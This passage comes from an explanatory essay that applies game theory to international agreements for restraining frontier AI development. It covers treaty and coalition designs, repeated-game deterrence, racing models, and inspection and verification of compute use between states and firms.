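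Their historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. They count about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons and only nine that have done so. They acknowledge that alliances explain some of this. Critics of the treaty worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. That worry is greater for AI, because the knowledge needed to build a useful system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to build a dangerous one.

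The bargain also lets the leader continue development, so it reduces the danger less than a mutual pause would. The leader must have something to offer in return, which is harder if the rival can already copy or steal the leader's models.

### A treaty built around Washington and Beijing

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines several of these tools. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, perhaps for decades. Both countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Each would check for itself whether the other was complying.

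The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little less than some well-known models of 2025 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips.

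MIRI proposes giving other states that join access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If these measures were not enough, members would impose sanctions and visa bans, and ultimately use force. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere. The leaders therefore could not offer a laggard their most advanced knowledge as an incentive, as they do in Stafford and Trager's model, but they could offer the use of existing systems.

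Joining would probably appeal to most countries, which have few advanced chips, trade heavily with China, the United States or both, and could not win an AI race. Scher and colleagues expect the two leaders to attract nearly all other states. Club theory supports this expectation if the two really acted together, because an outsider would then face penalties from both of the economies it depends on most.

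But chip controls and trade penalties can't persuade either of the two founding states to join, since that state would have to help impose them on itself. The draft describes a coalition whose leaders already fear superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. They assume that each of the two states values the delay more than what it gives up for it.

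The terms of withdrawal create another difficulty. A departing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its monitored chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence, and it would still face protective action if it then raced. This makes leaving much less attractive than in Barrett's model, where a state can leave without penalty, but it also makes states less willing to join. Suppose a state would gain 0.5 from membership if the agreement works, but sees a 20% chance that it will go wrong and that the state will want to leave. If leaving means a loss of 0.1, membership is worth 0.38 on average. If leaving means losing its chips, a loss of 3, membership is worth −0.2 and the state does not sign. The clause is also weakest against great powers, where it matters most. A small state might surrender its chips, but a great power that had decided to race would be unlikely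 to spend a year dismantling its data centres first.

### Coalitions that begin with middle powers

Another approach starts with middle powers, states too weak to win the AI race or to stop it alone. They share the danger of a catastrophe but have no realistic chance of the benefits of winning, so they have the clearest interest in restraint. If they do nothing, they must ally with one superpower and hope it respects their independence after it wins. Under one kind of proposal, they would instead form a binding coalition that restricts exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise from export controls to sanctions to full economic isolation until the superpowers joined.

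Middle powers face Barrett's problem among themselves. Suppose five of them could each cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point by withholding supplies. Each would lose 5 in a catastrophe, and each that withholds loses 0.12 from reduced trade and retaliation. Each power that withholds therefore gives all five, including itself, an expected benefit of 0.05. Those that withhold gain only if at least three do so. The stable coalition has three members, which gain 0.03 each, while the two outside gain 0.15 each. If all five joined, each would gain 0.13.

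The supplier countries have leverage because the chip industry has several bottlenecks, any one of which can stop the supply. A superpower needs the cooperation of the separate countries that make the chipmaking machines, the memory and the processors. But a government that cuts off supply by itself would bear all the retaliation. Some suppliers also depend on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Even a joint cutoff would take effect slowly, because both superpowers already have large stocks of chips.

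### The pact that leaves China out

Many of these suppliers are already joining Pax Silica, a group the US government launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. It grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes Taiwan among the participants and reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership.

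On November 15, 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, enforce their own protective policies more strongly, and set up five working groups. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report on the signing, points out that the declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding joint limits on exports to China. The pact is a club for securing the supplies its members need to race, and it includes no commitment to slow down.

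The United States has tried to make membership exclusive. In August, *Reuters* saw a draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). The letter warned that joining China's competing framework would probably mean exclusion from the American one, and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." This demand makes sense for a club because a state that can get the benefits of both frameworks has little reason to accept the duties of either.

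But members must also get something in return for joining. On November 16, the day after Singapore signed the declaration, the US Commerce Department put it among five countries whose companies need a licence to receive advanced American chips. The stated reason was a high risk of diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Singapore then had to agree with Washington on follow-up talks about keeping its access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). This gives other states a reason to doubt American offers, including any offer of computing power in return for restraint.

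China responded more sharply to the chip licensing rule than to the pact. Spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the pact, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). Mao would not say whether Xi would raise the pact with Trump. A day later, Guo Jiakun called the chip rule "typical economic coercion" and said that China would do what was necessary to protect its interests, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026). These responses suggest that Beijing minds losing chips more than it minds a declaration, though two press conferences are thin evidence and such phrases are routine. Neither the pact nor the rule stopped the Shenzhen summit on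 November 19. The text that the three presidents issued there, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

Exclusion can encourage restraint only if the excluded state can end it by changing course. Suppose China gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint, and losing access to chips subtracts 1.5. If it loses access whatever it does, racing gives 0.5 and restraint −0.5, so it races. If it loses access only by racing, racing still gives 0.5 but restraint gives 1, so restraint is the better choice. The November licensing rule is unconditional, as in the first case, because it depends on where the chips might go and not on whether Chinese developers slow down.

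Excluding a rival unconditionally can still gain time by slowing it down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap gives the leader less reason to race and the laggard more. An American government that used its lead to proceed carefully might therefore make the world safer for a while, but it would find it harder to bring China into an agreement.

It would also use up its leverage. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites an Associated Press investigation which found that American export controls were helping Chinese chip companies to grow and weakening Nvidia's position in China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and MIRI describes Chinese progress in chipmaking as slow, but both agree that China is making progress. Suppose that losing foreign chips lowers China's payoff by 1.5 times the share of its chips that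 come from abroad, and that restraint lowers it by 0.7. The threat of a cutoff is then strong enough to make restraint the better choice while that share is above 47%. China's loss from a cutoff would be 0.9 at a share of 60%, but only 0.3 at 20%. An offer to restore access in return for restraint is therefore worth most while China still depends on foreign chips.

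## Restraint kept up by the threat of renewed racing

If a member of an agreement faced a prisoner's dilemma only once, it would cheat. When the same states meet year after year, each can make its restraint depend on what the others did before, and a violator has to weigh this year's gain against later losses. Game theorists call this a repeated game. The simplest penalty in it is the race itself, since any member can resume development without the permission of a court or council. (Members in a trust game need assurance more than they need a threat.)

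### What a violation costs later

Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 a year while both show restraint and 1 a year while both race. A state that races while the other shows restraint gets 5 that year, and the other gets 0. Both states follow a grim trigger, which means they show restraint until someone races and then race forever. Whether this sustains restraint depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the next year's payoff relative to this year's.

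Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A violation brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The violator gains 2 once and then loses 2 every year. At δ = 0.5, the later losses total 2 in present value, equal to the gain.

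If a violation gave a state 9 rather than 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. If instead a joint race were worth −5 a year and restraining alone −6, a δ of 0.2 would be enough. A more dangerous race deters violations more strongly, provided that the states would still carry out the threat to race.

In this example they would, because a joint race is itself an equilibrium. More generally, patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to a one-shot equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) credits this result to the economist James Friedman.

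The discount factor, δ, also reflects the chance that the contest will end. If a government discounts the next year by 5% and sees a 20% chance that the contest will be over by then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. If it sees a 50% chance, its δ is 0.475, which is too low for the threat of renewed racing to deter it from cheating.

A known final year would be worse still, because nobody can punish a violation in that year, so both states race. Because they will race that year regardless, neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes that players in games with a fixed end build up refundable deposits, so that they have something to lose in the last rounds.

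### Why members may forgive

After a violation, the two states each get 1 a year from racing, but could each get 3 by restarting the agreement. If the violator expects the other state to see this, it has little reason to fear renewed racing.

A shorter punishment wastes less, but it has to last long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. One year of racing lowers the violator's payoff by 2δ, which is always less than the 2 it gained. Two years lower it by 2δ + 2δ², which is enough when δ is at least 0.62. The victim would still rather skip those two years of racing.

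The victim would not want to skip a punishment that it gains from. Suppose the violator must restrain itself for a year while the victim races, and both then return to the agreement. The victim gets 5 that year instead of 3. The violator gets 0 instead of 3, which cancels its gain from cheating when δ is at least two thirds. In an AI agreement, the violator would halt its programme until the other side had caught up. It would accept this only if it still had more to lose from a long race than from giving up its lead.

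### When many members must punish

In the earlier example of ten states, a state that restrains itself loses 1 and adds 0.3 to every state's payoff, including its own. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 2.0, and a lone racer gets 2.7. If everyone answers a violation by racing forever, the violator gains 0.7 once and then loses 2.0 a year, so a δ of 0.26 is enough to deter it. In theory, ten states can keep an agreement more easily than the two in the first example.

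But general racing also lowers the payoff of each of the nine innocent members by 2.0 a year. If they kept restraining without the violator, they would get 1.7 each. They therefore have good reason to leave the violation unpunished, in which case the violator keeps its 2.7 every year. As a compromise, some members can resume racing while the rest continue to restrain.

| Members still restraining after a violation | Violator's yearly payoff | Discount factor needed |
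|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 7 or more | at least 2.1 | none is enough |

*Refundable Deposits* finds the same trade-off in a game where players contribute to a common pot. If more players keep contributing after a violation, the violator earns more by free riding, so deterring it takes a larger final reward. The compromise also gives members unequal payoffs. When four members continue their restraint, they get 0.2 each, while the innocent members that have resumed racing get 1.2.

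A penalty aimed only at the violator, such as a chip embargo, spares the innocent, but it gives each member a reason to leave the punishing to others. Suppose each of the nine members can reduce the violator's payoff by 0.2 a year by giving up 0.1 of its own. Four participants are enough to deter cheating, because 0.8 exceeds the 0.7 that the violator gains each year. If all nine take part, any one of them can drop out and keep its 0.1 while the deterrent stays intact. Every member has this same incentive, and once six have dropped out, the violator gains more than it loses. The agreement therefore also needs a penalty for members that fail to punish.

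### Punishing one member and rewarding the others

The folk theorem shows that threats backed by further threats can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Each player has a worst payoff that the others can force on it even when it responds as well as it can. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than this worst payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for players who discount the future and must be willing to carry out every threat when the time comes. With two players, this version needs no further condition. After a violation, both players spend a set number of rounds using the strategy that most limits what the other can get, and if either stops early, the count restarts.

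With three players the theorem can fail. In one counterexample, each player picks one of two options, and all three get 1 if they pick the same option and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so the theorem would allow equilibria with average payoffs close to 0. But every equilibrium has an average payoff of at least one quarter. However the players mix their choices, there is always one option that at least two of them each pick with probability one half or more. The third player can pick that option too, for an expected payoff of at least one quarter in that round.

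The failure comes from the players having identical payoffs. Punishing usually hurts the punishers too, so they need to expect a better future from punishing than from refusing. In this game, the players can't reward the punishers without rewarding the violator just as much, or hurt a player who refuses to punish without hurting everyone.

Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition for three or more players: it must be possible to change each player's payoff separately. (In their terms, the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players.) Their strategy then has three phases:

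1. Everyone keeps the agreement until one player violates it.
2. The others hold the violator to its worst payoff for long enough to wipe out its gain. If a punisher refuses, this phase starts again with that punisher as the target.
3. Afterwards, every player except the latest target gets a small permanent bonus.

Suppose each punisher loses 1 in the year it punishes, and the bonus is 0.2 in every later year, perhaps from a share of the violator's computing power. The bonus is worth 0.2δ/(1 − δ) today, which makes up for the loss when δ is at least about 0.83. A government with a δ of 0.8 would need a bonus of 0.25 a year.

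*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) showed that a weaker condition is enough, which is that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players have equivalent payoffs if they rank all outcomes, and all gambles over them, in the same way. Very close allies might come near to this. If a penalty on one hurts the other equally, neither can reliably punish the other.

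A shared catastrophe makes members' payoffs more alike because it harms everyone at once. Trade and access to chips make payoffs less alike, since a coalition can give these benefits to one state and withhold them from another. An AI agreement that includes them probably meets the theorem's formal condition. But tiny differences between payoffs are enough for the theorem only because it assumes players are as patient as necessary, and real governments may need large rewards. The theorem also assumes that everyone sees every past action, which is false when a violation is secret. And it does not predict restraint, because permanent racing is also an equilibrium.

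### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The danger of racing is constant in the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it grows as capabilities outrun safety. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate (roughly, a chance per year) that rises or stays the same as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β.

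The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, which means developing up to the threshold and then moving along with it. If they are already somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and a firm that is ahead may wait for its rival.

For example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, *g* is one half, and the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the leading firm crosses the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, and if both pace, by 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth but also brings the hazard. If the hazard is below 5%, pacing cannot last, because either firm can start racing and do at least as well as in a joint race.

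The upper boundary comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, it gives up 10 percentage points of its 20% growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is above 10%, the leader prefers to slow down even though its rival won't, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard | In the illustration | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
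|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 5% | Only racing |
| Between the two boundaries | 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 10% | Only pacing |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

The middle region resembles the trust game. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows until a determined rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

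Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. With *g* at 0.8, they fall to 2% and 4%, because racing adds little growth beyond what pacing allows. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does patience when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater risks later in the race. Stronger rivalry widens the middle region, which runs from 2.5% to 10% when β is 15% instead of 10% and *g* is back at one half.

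Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may start too far above the threshold to adopt it. With a discount rate of 12% and a hazard of 8%, the model's formulas imply that two equal firms would pause together for up to about 3.1 years while safety caught up. If catching up took longer, both would keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also connect their model to the grim trigger. For a wide range of profit functions, and if the hazard stays below the upper boundary, the threat of a permanent race keeps both firms pacing exactly when each prefers pacing forever to racing forever. The extra gain from a surprise violation, the 5 in the first example, does not matter because the rival sees and answers the violation immediately.

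### A lag before anyone notices

In practice, a developer can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. When Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and deployment, a developer can again gain from a surprise violation. The violator races while its rival, unaware, keeps to the pace of the threshold. Once the rival responds, both develop at full speed, so the violator never loses its lead.

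The longest lag that pacing can survive rises with the hazard. With the same illustrative numbers, it is about 1.5 years at a hazard of 5.5%, three years at 6% and 11 years at 8%. Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below the lower boundary, and survives any lag when it is above the upper one. Firms near the lower boundary could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

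Faster news does not always help firms that distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, news of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In one example, a continuing race brings disaster after a year on average, and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still stop together, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, so both race until disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worth the risk.

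Both models describe two firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might also apply to the United States and China. That is a conjecture, as is any extension of the paper's three regions to more firms. States may value dominance more than profit, and a third player would bring back the question of who punishes whom. However, *Racing to Ruin* shows that, for any number of firms, rivals who see every stop immediately all stop by the same point.

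### When supremacy is near

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) had already identified a situation in which retaliation fails. They model a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe team pays for precautions and develops at speed 1. An unsafe team develops *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. A reciprocating team starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games.

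If supremacy is only a few rounds away, the final prize outweighs anything teams earn earlier. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids a setback gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, and gets it *s* times as fast. Safety tends to spread when 0.5 is greater than 1.5*s*(1 − *p*), or when *p*, the risk of a setback, exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5 the threshold is 78%, although the teams would all be better off safe at any risk above 33%. With five teams in each race, the threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team.

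The threshold is the same for reciprocating teams as for teams that are always safe, because a reciprocator responds only after one round, and by then it has lost the race. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which models the same kind of race, also finds that adding a reciprocating strategy does not make outcomes safer.

If supremacy is far away, earnings along the way matter more and reciprocity works. Suppose precautions cost 1 a round, the market is worth 4 a round and nobody monitors the teams. By the formulas of Han and colleagues, unconditional safety then spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 64%, while reciprocal safety spreads if it is above 25%. An earlier draft, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), adds that announcing that human-level AI is imminent might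 speed up the race and weaken precautions.

The result for a short race depends on the harsh assumption that a team loses its entire share of the prize if it plays a single safe round against an unsafe rival. A reciprocator that could still catch up would do better. Retaliation is also an odd punishment in this game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a later test of the game, makes clear that two unsafe teams earn more per round than two safe ones, apart from the risk of a setback.

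### Violations that leave no one to answer

The same problem limits every threat to race later. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a violation might have a probability *w* of giving the violator a decisive lead. The violator would then get 5 every year, and the other state could do nothing to stop it. Otherwise, the race would resume and each state would get 1 a year. The condition for restraint would change from δ ≥ 0.5 to δ(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.5.

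A state with a δ of 0.9 then keeps the agreement only while *w* is below 44%. If dominance is worth 10 a year instead of 5, the limit falls to about 20%. Even at 5, no amount of patience is enough once *w* exceeds one half. This case never arises for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because a violator's lead raises its profits without shutting its rival out of the market. It does arise for states that believe a breakout is possible, and a shorter response window raises *w*. Above the limit, members have to stop a violation before it succeeds.

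## Detecting secret violations

Members can't stop or punish a violation until they find it, and they can't look everywhere at once. Game theorists call this problem an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to deter a party that may gain by cheating. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to arms-control studies in the 1960s and describes its later spread to auditing and environmental protection.

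### How often to inspect

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out the arms-control version. A state gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats, it gains *d* when inspectors miss the violation and loses *b* when they find it. If they find it with probability *D*, cheating is worth (1 − *D*)*d* − *Db* on average. This is below 0, so that the state does better to comply, when

*D* > *d*/(*b* + *d*).

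If a cheater gains 1 when undetected and loses 3 when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter cheating, counting only detection before a breakout. Just above that level, almost three out of four violations would still succeed, but cheating would lose on average. A larger gain requires much better inspection. If undetected cheating gained 12 instead of 1, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%.

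Inspections also cost something, so both sides act unpredictably. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 0.4 and is certain to expose any violation. A violation harms the inspector by 10 if it stays secret and by 2 if a visit exposes it. If the state always complied, the inspector would stop visiting to save the cost, and the state would then cheat. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that both sides choose at random. The inspector visits 25% of the time, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the state. The state cheats 5% of the time, or 0.4/(10 − 2), which makes visiting and not visiting equally good for the inspector.

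A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium, because the cheating rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 3 to 9, the inspector visits only 10% of the time and the state still cheats 5% of the time. Halving the inspector's cost per visit would halve the cheating rate.

An inspector can do better by committing in advance to visit slightly more than 25% of the time, whatever it expects to find. The state then has no reason to cheat. Avenhaus calls this inspector leadership. The commitment must be binding, because an inspector facing a compliant state would rather save its money. A treaty that fixes the inspection rate and funds the inspections in advance would help.

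A fixed quota of visits is a weaker commitment, because the inspected state knows when the visits have run out. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out how to spread a limited number of inspections over time. Suppose a treaty allows one visit a year and a state could cheat in any one quarter, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 3. Under von Stengel's formulas, the visit falls in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/7 and in the last with probability 4/7. If the inspector announces these probabilities, the state complies as long as the visit is still to come. But in three years out of seven, the visit comes before the last quarter, and the state can then cheat safely. If the inspector could visit in any quarter with a probability just above 25%, no quarter would be safe for cheating, and the inspector would still make only about one visit a year on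 average.

### One inspector, many parties

Now suppose the inspector can check one randomly chosen party per period. Each party's chance of being checked is 50% with two parties and 25% with four, the threshold at which the expected gain from cheating is zero. With five parties the chance falls to 20%, and a cheater can expect to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Deterring all five would require either a penalty above 4 or an average of more than 1.25 checks per period.

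Avenhaus reports that, in arms control, inspectors should put more effort where parties gain more from cheating. If only two of the five parties gain 1 from cheating and the other three gain 0.2, a detection rate just above 6.25% is enough to deter each of those three. The required rates for all five then add up to about 69%, which one inspector can manage. In an AI agreement, most of the effort would go to the few states with enough chips to build a dangerous system.

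A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to notice, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that a verification system detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. If inspectors would discover a forbidden training run in a declared data centre 90% of the time, but a hidden data centre only 15% of the time, a cheat will build a hidden one and the agreement will fail the 25% test.

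### False alarms

Inspectors may also accuse a state that has complied. An unusual surge in a data centre's electricity use could come from a banned training run or from a popular new product. If each honest state faces a 5% chance of a wrongful accusation per period, the chance of at least one such accusation is about 10% with two states (1 − 0.95²) and about 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵). If states answered every accusation by racing, an agreement that no state violated would last about ten periods on average with two states and 4.4 with five.

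Most accusations can be false when cheating is rare. Suppose that 2% of parties cheat, and that inspectors catch half of the cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest parties. In 1,000 checks, they would accuse about 10 cheats and 49 honest parties, so only about one accusation in six would be correct.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that complies may be accused anyway. If a state loses 3 from a wrongful accusation, the same as from a correct one, an honest state expects to lose 0.15 per period. The chance of detection must then exceed about 29%, instead of 25%, to deter cheating. Inspectors can demand stronger evidence before making an accusation, but they will then miss more real violations. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best to accept just enough false alarms that the state is willing to comply.

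### Penalties that keep honest states out

Members might try to make up for poor detection with heavier penalties, but these give an honest state less reason to join, because it might be punished by mistake. Suppose membership is worth 0.4 per period to an honest state before accounting for that risk, staying outside is worth 0, and undetected cheating still gains 1. The next table shows which penalties deter cheating and which leave membership worthwhile for an honest state, if members punish a wrongly accused state as severely as a cheat.

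| Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest state | Cheating doesn't pay if the penalty is | Honest states join if the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | above 5.3 | below 8 |
| 10% | 5% | above 18 | below 8 |
| 10% | 2.5% | above 12 | below 16 |

In the first row, a penalty of 6 or 7 deters cheating and still lets honest states join. In the second row, no penalty does both. Members still cheat when the penalty is 7, and no honest state joins when it is 19. Halving the rate of false alarms makes an agreement possible again, even if detection doesn't improve.

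A state decides whether to join based on the error rate it expects. If it suspects that the inspectors are biased and puts its chance of wrongful punishment at 10%, it will refuse to join if the penalty is above 4, however fair the inspectors really are. Better detection can ease the conflict between deterrence and participation, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that faster detection can help and still cost too much for states to join voluntarily.

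### Witnesses who check each other

Additional members give inspectors more to check, but they can also report what they see other members do. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, studied repeated games in which only some players see what a given player does, but all can publicly announce what they saw. They found that if at least two others observe each player, and players are patient enough (their discount factor is close enough to 1), they can sustain cooperation and essentially the same wide range of outcomes as in the folk theorem, where everyone sees everything.

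The second observer matters because a single witness can lie safely. A rival could invent a violation and an ally could hide one, and the other members would have only one state's word against another's. With two witnesses, members can penalise both whenever their reports differ, so neither gains by lying alone. Two witnesses who agree on a lie can still deceive everyone else, so choosing close allies would be unwise.

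The United States and China can't meet this condition on their own, since each would have only one observer. They would need a third member that can see what both are doing. Companies face the same problem. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. In such an arrangement, each company's only observer is a competitor.

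Aoyagi (2005) points out that the observers in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model see a player's actions perfectly. Outside observers of AI development have to infer developers' actions from clues such as electricity use and chip purchases, and may not learn for months what a developer's internal models can do. Cross-checking can still reduce errors. Suppose one observer notices 60% of violations and wrongly suspects an honest state 5% of the time. If three observers like this judge independently and members act only when at least two agree, they catch 65% of violations and wrongly accuse an honest state only 0.7% of the time. With five parties, the chance of at least one wrongful accusation per period falls from 23% to under 4%.

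The improvement disappears if all three observers rely on the same satellite images or the same country's intelligence, because they will make the same mistakes. Observation also costs money. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2003) shows that public announcements still allow nearly efficient outcomes when monitoring is expensive, again if players are patient enough. Governments may not be that patient if they expect the AI race to end within a few years.

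### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often can't let inspectors in, because the access that proves a state is complying may also help an enemy attack it. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms race. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always agree to enough inspection to deter cheating, however tempting it was.

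Real inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a military base has no banned weapons may also show inspectors how to destroy the base. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to use what it learns.

Suppose that satellites and spies would detect 10% of violations in a closed state, and that detection rises steadily to 100% as the state opens up. To reach the 25% threshold, the state must be about 17% open. Suppose also that the inspecting state gets a payoff of 2 from keeping the agreement and 1 from attacking a closed rival. If full openness would add 2 to the value of an attack, the agreement is safe from attack up to 50% openness, and the two sides can settle on any level between 17% and 50%. If full openness would add 8, the agreement is safe only up to 12.5%, which is too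 little to deter cheating, so no level of inspection works even though both states would prefer an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, while the United States was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. To prove that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected his life. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

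Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused such inspections, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were.

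Other arms control scholars blame domestic politics more than this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because security fears rule out the inspections that would satisfy them. The arms races Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure how many agreements the trade-off prevented.

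Satellites can observe the construction of a large data centre, but the work inside is harder to verify because the same chips can run a popular chatbot or train a forbidden system. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn how the model works, what the army uses it for, or how to steal it.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could use a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, though each side would have to trust the inspector not to pass its secrets to the other. Better sensors can also help. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the treaty banned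 the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and that a detector told them apart by their neutron emissions. The detector revealed whether a missile was legal without exposing its design. No comparable instrument can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

### What verifiers could check

Washington and Beijing would each report on themselves through the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026. They could use it to warn each other of an accident, but it wouldn't expose a violation that either government wanted to hide.

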